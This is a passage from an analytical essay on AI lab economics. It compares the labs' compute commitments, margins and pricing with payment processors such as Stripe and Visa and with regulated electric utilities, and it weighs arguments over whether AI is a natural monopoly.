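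Owning the hardware makes even more of the cost fixed. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the initial investment makes up about 89% of the yearly cost, excluding interest. A token therefore costs nearly twice as much to produce in a data centre running at half capacity as in a full one.

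### How much revenue would repay the investment

Narayanan and Kapur argue that volume cannot make up for low margins at the labs. They cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recouping that over five years would take $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year in profit. At a net margin of 5%, which they consider generous by airline standards, revenue would have to be 20 times that, or $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

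This calculation counts the investment twice. Net profit is what remains after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If companies spread $4 trillion over five years, they deduct $0.8 trillion a year before they report any net profit. They paid for the equipment when they bought it, so the deduction uses no cash in those years and the money is available to repay investors.

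With $16 trillion of revenue, the companies would have $0.8 trillion of net profit and another $0.8 trillion of cash from depreciation every year. Over five years that comes to $8 trillion on an investment of $4 trillion, a return of nearly 29% a year. The calculation would be right if the 5% were a margin before depreciation, but the airline margins that Narayanan and Kapur use for comparison are net margins, calculated after deducting the cost of the aircraft.

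A better version treats repayment as a cost and adds the net margin on top:

revenue = (repayment + running costs of the data centres) ÷ (1 − other costs as a share of revenue − net margin)

Investors also want a return. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives one example, 9% interest on notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The table uses that rate and repays the whole investment in equal instalments over five years. It assumes running costs in the same proportion as in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre, and other costs at 49% of revenue, as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

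| Investment | $4 trillion | $8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly repayment with interest | $1.03tn | $2.06tn |
| Yearly running costs | $0.09tn | $0.19tn |
| Yearly revenue for a 5% net margin | $2.4tn | $4.9tn |
| Yearly revenue according to Narayanan and Kapur | $16tn | $32tn |

The corrected figures are less than a sixth of the originals. They leave out tax, and they depend on how long the chips stay useful. If the investment had to be repaid in three years, the revenue needed would be $3.6 trillion to $7.3 trillion. But salaries and marketing would probably take a smaller share of such large revenue than they do at Anthropic today.

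Narayanan and Kapur's broader worry still holds after the correction. Even $2.4 trillion is about 36 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The labs would not have to earn all of it, because companies such as Google also use AI infrastructure for their own products. But the industry still needs enough sales to cover its costs, many of which it has already promised to pay. The thin margin is no longer the problem. A net margin of 30% would require more than twice as much revenue on the same investment, because profit comes on top of repayment.

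### Committed costs and uncommitted customers

Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside the total.

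Customers have promised far less in return. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been giving up some margin to reduce the risk, by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

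Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much, even after counting those who left. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, enough to cover about two years of payments at the coming year's rate.

Some of Anthropic's commitments bind it more firmly than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Its contract with SpaceX is much looser. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if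 demand falls, and SpaceX can take the capacity back if someone offers more.

Some of Anthropic's funding may also depend on its sales. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets. If Google does, a fall in demand could reduce Anthropic's revenue and its access to funding at the same time.

OpenAI has taken on obligations that will outlast many generations of models. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that it signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a ten-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio. Building and equipping ten gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs.

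Nvidia carries part of the risk in Ohio because it is backing the first phase's financing. Kanchwala puts that phase at five gigawatts, while Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts it at 4.25.

OpenAI has also contracted for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). In November it promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). The promise protects local residents from higher bills but leaves OpenAI with costs that a utility might otherwise have spread among all its customers.

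When a lab commits its costs in advance, its planned margin is also the largest revenue shortfall it can absorb without making a loss. The table compares the profit of the lab from the earlier example, which plans for revenue of $100 billion and costs of $95 billion, with that of a lab whose costs are $70 billion.

| Revenue compared with plan | Planned margin of 5% | Planned margin of 30% |
|---|---|---|
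| On plan | $5bn | $30bn |
| 5% below | $0 | $25bn |
| 20% below | −$15bn | $10bn |
| 40% below | −$35bn | −$10bn |

If a lab expects its revenue to triple and it grows 2.85-fold, revenue is 5% below plan. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If it had planned for another 144% in the third, its revenue would have been 40% below plan, enough to turn even a planned margin of 30% into a loss.

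Amodei's answer is to order less compute. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. This protects the company from bankruptcy but leaves it short of compute when demand is strong. Anthropic then has to turn customers away or buy at short notice, as it did with $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter. If that compute cost 20% more than it would have under long-term contracts, the premium equaled about 5% of the quarter's revenue. A lab that had planned on a 5% margin would have lost all of it by selling more than it expected.

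Plenty of businesses live safely on thin margins. *Unit economics vs. the singularity* suggests that Anthropic might end up closer to Walmart, with a profit margin of 3%, than to Microsoft, with 43%. But a shop that sells less can order less. If some costs fall in line with sales, the shortfall that a business can absorb is

planned margin ÷ (1 − those costs as a share of revenue)

A shop that keeps 3% of its revenue as profit and spends 75% of it on stock can lose 12% of its sales before it makes a loss. A lab with the same margin and all its compute committed can lose only 3% of its sales. To run safely on Walmart's margin, a lab would need suppliers who let it pay only for the compute it uses, or customers who commit to it for as long as it commits to its suppliers.

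## What payment infrastructure earns, and why

The banks and card networks behind Stripe charge it only when a payment goes through, so its largest cost falls whenever its customers sell less. When Altman said he would accept low margins, Patrick Collison offered him "tips and tricks" for running a low-margin business, according to Stripe's transcript. But Stripe's margin is low only as a share of the total value of the payments it processes.

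### Where the money from a $100 payment goes

Suppose someone buys a $100 pair of shoes online with a Visa credit card, and the shop uses Stripe.

1. Stripe, the shop's payment processor, sends the card details to Visa's network.
2. Visa passes the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves it.
3. The bank pays out $100 minus interchange, a fee it keeps for lending the money, covering fraud and funding the customer's card rewards.
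4. Visa bills the banks on both sides of the payment for using its network.
5. Stripe deducts its own fee and pays the shop the rest.

Sacra estimates that Stripe charges about 3% of each payment and keeps about 0.40% after paying everyone else. Visa earned $40.0 billion on $14.2 trillion of payments in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, or about 28 cents per $100. Together, these figures suggest that of the roughly $3 charged on a $100 payment, Stripe keeps about 40 cents, Visa gets about 28 cents, and others get the remaining $2.32 or so.

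| Who | Keeps |
|---|---|
| The shop | $97.00 |
| The customer's bank, with a little for partner banks | $2.32 |
| Stripe | $0.40 |
| Visa | $0.28 |

The split varies widely. Visa's 28 cents is an average that includes services sold to banks and extra fees on foreign payments. European Union law caps interchange on most consumer credit cards at 0.3%, which leaves the bank with far less than it gets here.

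### Take rates and margins

A payment company's take rate is its revenue as a share of the money it handles:

take rate = revenue ÷ payment volume

Stripe's take rate is about 3% if revenue includes everything it charges, and less than 0.5% if revenue includes only what it keeps. The table uses the second definition. The figures for Stripe and Adyen, a publicly traded Dutch payment processor, come from SaaStr's *5 interesting learnings from Stripe at $6.8 billion in revenue*, which takes Stripe's revenue and cash flow from a report in The Information.

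| | Stripe, 2025 | Adyen, 2025 | Visa, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment volume | $1.9tn | €1.39tn | $14.2tn |
| Revenue after fees passed on | $6.8bn | €2.36bn | $40.0bn |
| Take rate | 0.36% | 0.17% | 0.28% |
| Free cash flow margin | 47% | 46% | |
| Operating margin | | | 60% |

Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment. It usually overstates the profitability of a company that pays its staff partly in shares. Stripe doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't calculate its operating margin. Adyen's margin before interest, tax and depreciation was 53%.

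Stripe's free cash flow was $3.2 billion, or 0.17% of its payment volume. If it charged 3% on every payment, its total fees were about $57 billion, and its free cash flow was just under 6% of those fees. It was 47% of the revenue Stripe kept. Only the first two percentages fit the description of a low-margin business, and both payment volume and total fees include money that Stripe passes on.

The accounts of Stripe's Dublin unit show how misleading this can be. The unit made $72.3 million in 2024 after $29.5 million of tax, a pre-tax margin of 2%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Revenues at Stripe Dublin unit soar by 34% to a record $5.12bn* (2025). It handles sales outside the Americas, yet its revenue roughly matched SaaStr's estimate for the whole company that year, so its revenue must include fees that it passes on to banks and networks. Sacra appears to have used the unit's profit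 as the figure for all of Stripe. The unit's pre-tax profit has since risen to $445 million, according to The Irish Times' *Pretax profits at Collison brothers’ Stripe unit in Dublin hit $445m* (2026).

Stripe's revenue rose by 41% in the first half of 2026 and its free cash flow by 43%, according to a letter to investors reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Part of the growth comes from the labs, because Stripe processes payments for OpenAI and Anthropic and takes a small cut, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Harnesses AI Billing Deals to Diversify Payments Empire* (2026).

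Visa is larger and probably more profitable. trend.at's *Visa erzielt Rekordumsatz von 46 Milliarden Dollar* (2026) reports revenue of $46 billion and net profit of $23.5 billion for the year to September 2026. That is a net margin of 51%. MarketBeat's *Visa (V) Financials* gives a pre-tax profit of $28.1 billion, or 61% of revenue.

### Why the card network earns so much

Shops accept Visa because their customers carry it, and people carry it because shops accept it. Economists call this a two-sided network effect, because each side gains when the other grows. A new network has to win over both sides at once. If spending were spread evenly, a network with a tenth of all shops and a tenth of all cardholders could handle only 1% of payments, and one with half of each could handle a quarter.

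Visa also spends little to process one more payment. According to *Visa Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (Ryder, 2026), the company reported 281 billion transactions for the year, which works out to about 16 cents of revenue each. Its operating expenses in the previous year were about 6 cents per transaction, including marketing, salaries and lawsuits.

Visa's network does not give it complete freedom over its prices, because large banks can threaten to issue Mastercard cards instead. Visa therefore pays them and other large clients to stay. Visa reports that these client incentives came to $4.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Its net revenue after incentives was $10.9 billion in the same quarter, calculated by subtracting the other quarter from the half-year total in Visa (2026), so it handed back about 28% of what it charged.

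Visa increasingly earns money from services sold on top of the network, such as fraud detection and marketing. Ryder reports that these brought in $14 billion in the 2026 financial year, 30% more than the year before at constant exchange rates. They supplied about half of Visa's revenue growth.

### The antitrust case against Visa

In September 2024 the US Justice Department sued Visa for monopolising the market for debit card networks. Visa handled more than 60% of American debit payments and collected over $7 billion a year in fees on them. The government alleges that Visa protects this position by offering discounts to shops and processors that send it nearly all of their debit payments, and by paying technology companies that might build rival networks to become partners instead.

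The discounts matter because some payments can only go through Visa. In an invented example, a shop takes $100 million in debit payments, of which $60 million must go through Visa and $40 million could go through a rival. Visa charges 0.2% if it handles all the payments and 0.3% if it does not.

- If the shop stays loyal, it pays Visa $200,000.
- If it moves the $40 million, it still pays Visa $180,000 on the rest.

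If the rival charges more than $20,000 for the $40 million, a rate of 0.05%, the shop is worse off for leaving. That limit is a quarter of Visa's price, so a rival as efficient as Visa could still fail to win the business.

Visa says the government's suit has no merit and that the company faces plenty of competition, including from newer ways to pay. In June 2025 John Koeltl, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss the case, but he did not decide whether Visa had broken the law. If the government is right, part of Visa's margin comes from its contracts rather than the usefulness of a large network.

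### Charging a percentage and charging by the token

Stripe bases its fee on its customers' sales, not their profits, so a shop that sells at a loss pays the same percentage as a profitable one. But the shop owes the main fee only when a sale goes through, whereas an AI lab bills for tokens whether or not they lead to a sale.

Suppose a company tries ten AI projects, each using $10,000 of tokens. One succeeds and brings in $1 million of sales. A lab that bills by the token receives $100,000, whether or not any of the projects succeed. A lab that takes 3% of sales receives $30,000, and would have received nothing if all ten had failed.

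Token billing can reward a lab for having a less reliable model. If an attempt costs the customer $1 and succeeds half the time, the customer pays the lab an average of $2 per finished task. Raising the success rate to 80% cuts this to $1.25, so the lab's revenue rises only if customers want over 60% more tasks. If tokens are the customer's only cost, this requires a price elasticity above one, as with the Jevons paradox.

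Long answers create a similar problem. A lab makes 85 cents of gross profit on a dollar's worth of unnecessary text at a gross margin of 85%, but 50 cents at 50%, so a lower margin would weaken its incentive to pad answers. A lab that is short of compute also has less to gain from padding, because it could sell the same capacity to someone else.

Competition limits both problems. Customers who compare the cost of finished tasks will leave a lab whose model wastes tokens, and a lab that improves its model can win them. This protection is weakest for customers who cannot easily measure what they get.

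A lab would find it hard to charge a percentage of each sale, as Stripe does. Stripe sees each sale because the money passes through its systems, and nobody has to decide how much of the sale the payment caused. A lab sees only the tokens, and if a retailer's revenue rises after it starts using AI to write product descriptions, the cause might be the descriptions, a new advertisement or the weather.

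A percentage fee also suits Stripe's costs better than it would suit a lab's. Interchange is mostly a percentage of the payment, so Stripe's largest cost rises with its fee. A lab spends the same on inference for a task whether the customer earns $10 or $10,000 from it.

### Fees per outcome

A lab could come closer to Stripe's model by charging a fixed fee for each result, such as a resolved support request. OpenAI already does this with some large customers. Narayanan and Kapur quote its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence".

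Let F be the fee, c the lab's inference cost per attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the lab keeps trying until it succeeds, its expected cost is c ÷ p, and

gross margin = 1 − c ÷ (p × F)

The table compares a fee of $1 per result with token billing at 40 cents per attempt. Each attempt costs the lab 20 cents.

| Chance of success | Lab's cost per result | Lab's gross profit with a $1 fee | Customer's bill with tokens | Lab's gross profit with tokens |
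|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 40% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

The fixed fee lets the lab profit from making its model more reliable and removes any reason to write long answers. With token billing, the lab earns the most per result when its model performs worst, though it would probably have few customers at that price.

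Charging per result works only if both sides agree on what counts as a result. Narayanan and Kapur point out that a fee per resolved ticket encourages customers to put several problems into one ticket and vendors to close tickets without solving the problem. A support request may also look resolved because the person gave up. A contract could delay the fee until a week had passed without a complaint, but the lab would be paid later and the two sides would still argue over exceptions.

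Even with an honest measure, customers could choose which work to send. Suppose half of a company's tickets cost the lab 10 cents each and the other half cost $1.50. A fee of $1 per ticket looks profitable because the average cost is 80 cents. But if the company can also buy tokens, it can handle an easy ticket for perhaps 20 cents and send the lab only the hard ones, on which the lab loses 50 cents each. To avoid this, the lab would have to charge more for hard tickets, which requires knowing in advance which ones are hard.

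Narayanan and Kapur think outcome pricing is unlikely to spread soon. The labs have not built the means to track their customers' business processes, and results vary between firms. Established software companies spent decades placing teams with customers to learn those processes. The problem would be easier if a lab's agents worked inside the systems where companies keep their records, but the lab would then be much more than a supplier of metered intelligence. Customers also distrust OpenAI's plan to charge per task.

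Outcome fees do not protect a lab's margin by themselves. If two labs can each resolve the same ticket at a cost of 25 cents, one can undercut the other's $1 fee just as it could undercut a token price. Narayanan and Kapur treat these fees as a way for labs to take a larger share of the value their products create once customers find it hard to leave. A lab that wanted to remain a low-margin business would have to use the fees to leave more of that value with customers.

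### Network effects and the cost of research

AI largely lacks the network effects that are Visa's strongest protection. A law firm gains little when another law firm uses the same model. Narayanan and Kapur find no strong network effects so far, noting that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed and that Claude's plugins are too thin to keep customers from leaving. Labs could use each new customer's data to improve the model for the next, but companies have been reluctant to allow it.

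AI labs do learn something from how people use their models. Altman told Collison that feedback from programmers helped OpenAI find weaknesses in its coding models. But he also said that several labs' coding models became good at about the same time, so the feedback does not seem to have kept rivals out.

Research spending is the other large difference. Visa has to maintain and extend its network, but does not replace it every few months. Visa's total operating expenses were 40% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year, while Anthropic's research and development alone was about 60% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If Visa had spent a further 60% of its revenue on research, its operating margin would have been zero.

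Stripe and Adyen lack Visa's dominance, and large merchants can make them compete for business. They still turn nearly half of their revenue into cash, partly because handling more payments adds little to their costs. Labs have a similar advantage within a single generation of models, as Anthropic's gross margin shows, but they have to spend most of the proceeds on developing the next generation.

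### Why customers stay with Stripe

Altman has said that customers stay with a good provider such as Stripe, and he has also forecast thin margins for AI. These can both be true if customers stay but negotiate lower prices. SaaStr reports that Shopify, Lyft and DoorDash negotiated lower rates from Stripe as they grew, and also added other processors. Adyen, which serves mostly large companies, earns less than half as much as Stripe per dollar processed.

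The difference between the two take rates is 0.19% of sales. A shop with $10 million of yearly sales would save at most $19,000 by getting Adyen's average rate, and a few weeks of a programmer's time could cost that much. This is partly why small customers stay with their provider. A company with $10 billion of yearly sales would save $19 million, which is worth a long negotiation.

Tokens are often a much larger expense than payment fees. A company that sells an AI product may spend a substantial part of its revenue on inference, so even a small customer can have good reason to switch to a cheaper model, as Lindy did. An office worker on a $20 subscription is more like Stripe's small shops, and a lab could reasonably expect more loyalty from such subscribers.

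In August 2026 Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, which makes it easier to switch between AI models. Axios puts the price at more than $8 billion. OpenRouter charges a fee of up to 5.5%, while Stripe keeps 0.36% after passing on card fees. SaaStr concludes from these figures that routing earns about 15 times the margin of processing payments, but this overstates the difference because OpenRouter still has to pay its costs out of the 5.5%.

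### What a lab could copy

Payments companies support one part of Altman's proposal, the idea that a supplier can charge very little compared with what its customers earn, grow as they grow, and make a great deal of money. But although Stripe takes only a small share of its customers' sales, it keeps a large share of its own revenue, so a lab with a 5% operating margin would be much less like Stripe than Altman's comparison implies.

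A lab charging like Stripe would also need a very large volume of customer sales. Stripe's take rate measures what it keeps after passing on card fees, and the nearest equivalent for a lab is the revenue left after paying for inference. Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after serving its customers in the first half of 2026, which was not enough to cover its research and other costs. For Anthropic to earn that amount at 0.36% of customers' sales, those customers would have needed to sell $3.9 trillion in six months, about four times Stripe's average pace in 2025. Stripe says its volume that year was equivalent to 1.6% of the world's economic output.

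## What makes a business a utility

Altman has also called intelligence a utility, a word that can mean three different things.

- A metered service charges customers for the amount they use. Taxis do this, and so does every lab with an API.
- A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. The term describes costs, however the firm bills and whatever the law says.
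- A regulated utility is a company with legal duties, mainly to serve everyone in its area at prices that a public body approves.

The three descriptions are easy to confuse because the company that owns a city's power lines usually fits all of them. Altman's remark about the meter is only about billing. The steady profits that investors associate with utilities come from having no competitors and a regulator who sets prices high enough to cover costs, and a company can charge by the meter without having either.

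### How electricity became a regulated monopoly

Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's private secretary, took over the small Chicago Edison company in 1892. At the time, power could travel only about half a mile from a station, so most stations served rich business districts. In PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*, the historian says Insull wanted to supply the whole city from a few very large stations, at a price ordinary people could afford.

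His method depended on the load factor, a station's average output as a share of its maximum. A station costs about as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy. Suppose a station can produce 1,000 kilowatts and costs $87,600 a year to own and 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to fuel.

1. Evening lighting uses 20% of what the station could produce in a year. Each kilowatt-hour must bring in 5 cents for the station and 1 cent for fuel, so the price is 6 cents.
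2. The company offers ice makers power at night, when the station would otherwise stand idle, for 2 cents. This is a third of the lighting price but twice the cost of the fuel.
3. If the ice makers use as much power as the lights, they contribute $17,520 towards the station. The price of lighting can fall to 5 cents.

Insull made such deals with ice companies and all-night restaurants. His largest customers were the streetcar and elevated railway companies, whose contracts helped him finance the giant Fisk Street station of 1903. He also gave away 10,000 electric irons to households that signed up for service. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, describes his "cut-and-try" pricing, in which lower rates attracted demand that used more of the equipment's capacity. Low rates also undercut his competitors, and within ten years he had a virtual monopoly on central-station power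 in Chicago, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago.

Early electric utilities are a closer precedent for Altman's plan than Stripe is. The average American household paid about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the start of the twentieth century and 5.6 cents in 1932. The share of homes with electricity rose from 8% in 1907 to 67% in 1932. But an AI lab has less to gain than a utility from using low prices to fill quiet hours, because it can use idle chips for research.

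Insull also wanted the state to protect his monopoly. In June 1898 he told the industry's annual convention that competition frightened investors and made capital expensive (reprinted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*). He proposed that each company have exclusive control of its territory and that public bodies fix its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit". McDonald (1958) writes in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* that Insull's demand for public control shocked his contemporaries. Other executives came to accept the idea when they began to fear that cities would take over their companies, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*. Wisconsin, New York and other states set up regulatory commissions from 1907 on.

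Insull's argument about capital was sound for power stations, but it is weaker for AI. A $1 billion station paid off over 30 years costs $65 million a year at 5% interest and $97 million at 9%, about 50% more. $1 billion of chips paid off over five years costs $231 million a year at 5% and $257 million at 9%, only 11% more. A protected lab could borrow more cheaply, but its customers would benefit much less.

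Regulating local prices did not protect investors in Insull's holding companies. From 1912 he built a pyramid of these companies, which let people with small shareholdings control many utilities, and sold shares door to door. The pyramid collapsed in the Depression, but the Chicago power company survived. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud.

### Power too cheap to meter

The slogan Altman borrowed dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Some of his defenders later said he meant nuclear fusion, then a secret project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers and concludes that he was speaking for himself about fission.

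Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel still leaves $80 for stations, wires and staff. The trade journal *Electrical World* said utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

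The cost of building a nuclear station then rose from about $150 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971 to more than $1,200 in the early 1980s. Utilities cancelled 63 planned reactors between 1975 and 1980.

AI data centres have a similar cost structure. Running costs, including electricity, are only about a tenth of the yearly cost of the data centre Epoch AI treats as typical, so free power would barely change the price of a token. Altman's version of the promise is still more plausible than Strauss's, because better chips and software get more tokens out of each dollar of equipment, whereas nuclear power made fuel cheaper but left the station expensive. Prices for a given AI capability have fallen much faster than electricity prices ever did.

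### How a regulator sets a utility's profit

The usual American method is rate-of-return regulation. The regulator works out how much revenue the utility needs and then sets prices to raise that amount:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + rate base × allowed return

The rate base is the value of the utility's plant and equipment, minus the depreciation already charged. The allowed return is an average of the interest rate on the utility's debt and its return on equity. Return on equity is the shareholders' yearly profit as a share of the money they put in. Aii's *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* (2026) describes the aim as a return low enough to protect customers but high enough to attract capital.

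Regulators allowed American electric utilities an average return on equity of 9.84% in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). Suppose a utility has a rate base of $10 billion, half of it from lenders at 5% and half from shareholders at that average. The combined return is 7.42%. Leaving out tax, its yearly accounts are:

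| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running costs | $1.50bn |
| Depreciation | $0.40bn |
| Interest on $5bn of debt | $0.25bn |
| Profit on $5bn of equity | $0.49bn |
| Allowed revenue | $2.64bn |

If customers use 20 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The shareholders earn a modest return on their money, yet the utility keeps 19% of its revenue as profit. Some real utilities keep more. Utility Dive reports 2025 net margins of 27.44% for Florida Power & Light, 27.16% for MidAmerican Energy and 22.57% for Georgia Power. These are among the highest in the industry.

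The two measures differ because a power company needs so much capital for each dollar of sales:

net margin = return on equity × equity ÷ revenue

The utility in the example has $1.89 of equity per dollar of revenue. A grocer with 10 cents of equity per dollar would have a net margin of 1% at the same return on equity. So a company that wants to be like a utility has no particular reason to aim for a thin margin on its sales.

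The formula gives a different result for a lab. On the same financing terms, and with depreciation spread evenly over five years, Epoch AI's $38 billion data centre would need average revenue of about $10.2 billion a year, of which $1.1 billion, or 11%, would be profit for shareholders. If salaries and other costs took another 49% of revenue, as they did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the revenue needed would rise to $20 billion and the net margin would fall to 5.6%.

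A lab could therefore give its shareholders a utility's return on a margin of about 5%, but it would be hard to persuade them to accept that return. Under long-standing Supreme Court decisions, a utility's return should match what other businesses with similar risks earn, and a lab's risks are much greater than a utility's. If people use 10% less electricity, the regulator can raise the price so that the utility still recovers its costs, and most customers have nowhere else to go. A regulator could also let a lab raise its price, but could not stop customers from moving to a competitor.

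### The incentive to overbuild

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this kind of regulation can reward a utility for using more capital than it needs. If the allowed return is higher than investors require, every extra dollar in the rate base adds to shareholders' profit.

Suppose demand on hot afternoons is about to exceed what a utility can supply. The utility could pay some customers $6 million a year to use less power at those times, or spend $100 million on equipment that lasts 30 years. On the financing terms above, the equipment would cost customers an average of $7.2 million a year. The utility passes on the payments as a running cost, without profit. But if shareholders would accept a return of 8% and the regulator allows 9.84%, the equipment gives them about $0.5 million a year more than they need, so the utility prefers it even though it costs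 customers more.

Regulators try to prevent this with prudence reviews, which check whether an investment was justified before customers pay for it. The problem remains a concern, and Berkeley Lab's (2026) study of utilities' distribution costs covers "potential incentive misalignment". Mark Ellis, a former strategy chief at the energy company Sempra, has criticised allowed returns as too high, according to *Two of Texas' biggest investor-owned utilities record a big boost in profits* (2026) by the Energy and Policy Institute, a campaign group. The institute reports that second-quarter profits rose by 65% at one Texas utility and 43% at another after regulators had approved higher returns.

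A prudence review of an AI lab would be much harder. An engineer can estimate how much power a town will need, but nobody can reliably predict whether a $10 billion training run will produce a better model. The regulator would have to approve research spending based on little more than the lab's own claims, and the lab would earn more if it spent more.

### What natural monopoly means for AI

Price regulation makes most sense where competition would be wasteful. The formal test is whether costs are subadditive, which means that one firm can produce any given quantity more cheaply than two firms that divide it between them:

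C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the total cost of producing a quantity Q. The lab in the earlier example spends $10 billion a year on training and $0.30 per million tokens on inference. Two such labs would each have to pay for training.

| Tokens sold a year | Cost with one lab | Cost with two labs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quadrillion | $13bn | $23bn | 77% |
| 100 quadrillion | $40bn | $50bn | 25% |
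| 1,000 quadrillion | $310bn | $320bn | 3% |

This market is a natural monopoly at every size by the formal test, but the test doesn't measure how much that matters. At 100 quadrillion tokens, a second lab adds 10 cents to the average cost of a million tokens. If a monopolist raised its price by more than that, customers would be better off paying for two labs. McNish (2026) argues in the *Vermont Law Review* that economists have defined natural monopoly so strictly that it has become a "unicorn" that exists only in theory. McNish proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate a service as a natural monopoly.

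In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that each kind of AI application will probably end up with one or a few models. They cite the cost of training and the cost of good data, which companies have to clean and label and which websites such as Reddit have begun to charge for. The leader also benefits from its users, whose requests supply new training data. This improves the model and attracts more users, until the lead may become "insurmountable".

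Narechania and Sitaraman do not expect open models to prevent this. Companies that run such models at large scale still depend on a few cloud providers, and the model's developer can restrict what they do. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, required companies with very large applications to get Meta's approval. Narechania and Sitaraman also reject the idea that AI changes too quickly to regulate, because the industry's structure has been more stable than its products. Waiting would give the leading companies time to entrench themselves.

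Their remedies come mostly from the law of utilities and other networks.

- Structural separation would bar a company from certain related lines of business, so that a cloud provider, for example, could not favour its own AI products.
- Non-discrimination rules would make a lab serve all comers on similar terms at published prices, and in some cases a regulator would set the price.
- Interoperability rules could require a common API, so that a customer could switch models without rewriting software.
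- A public option would be a government service, such as a public cloud, that competes with private ones.
- Cooperative governance would give users ownership and control of a company, along with its surplus.

Interoperability rules and a public option are meant to increase competition, while price regulation makes it tolerable to have little competition. A common API would probably change less than Narechania and Sitaraman expected in 2024, because switching providers is already fairly easy.

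### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion on inference and took in more than $13 billion in 2025. A fixed cost of that size should not keep competitors out.

This comparison leaves out too much because it counts only one training run. A lab also pays for experiments, failed runs and the next model, and research takes most of Anthropic's compute. Goldstein and Salib also point out that a factory with high fixed costs eventually reaches capacity, and a second firm may then be able to build the next one more cheaply. A trained model has no such limit, because a lab can copy its parameters onto as many chips as it can obtain.

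Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that a follower can spend less than the leader did. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek later trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research behind it. They give two reasons why following should stay cheap.

Better methods halve the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about every eight months. By itself, this helps a follower only slowly. Matching a $1 billion run would still cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years.

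The other reason is that capability follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. In early research on scaling, ten times as much compute reduced a model's error in predicting text by about 11%. A follower that spent a tenth as much on compute as the leader would therefore have only about 12% more error.

Because rivals can catch up cheaply, no lab can keep a monopoly on a given level of capability for long, but the leaders still have pricing power at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib accept this and say that a lab can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do.

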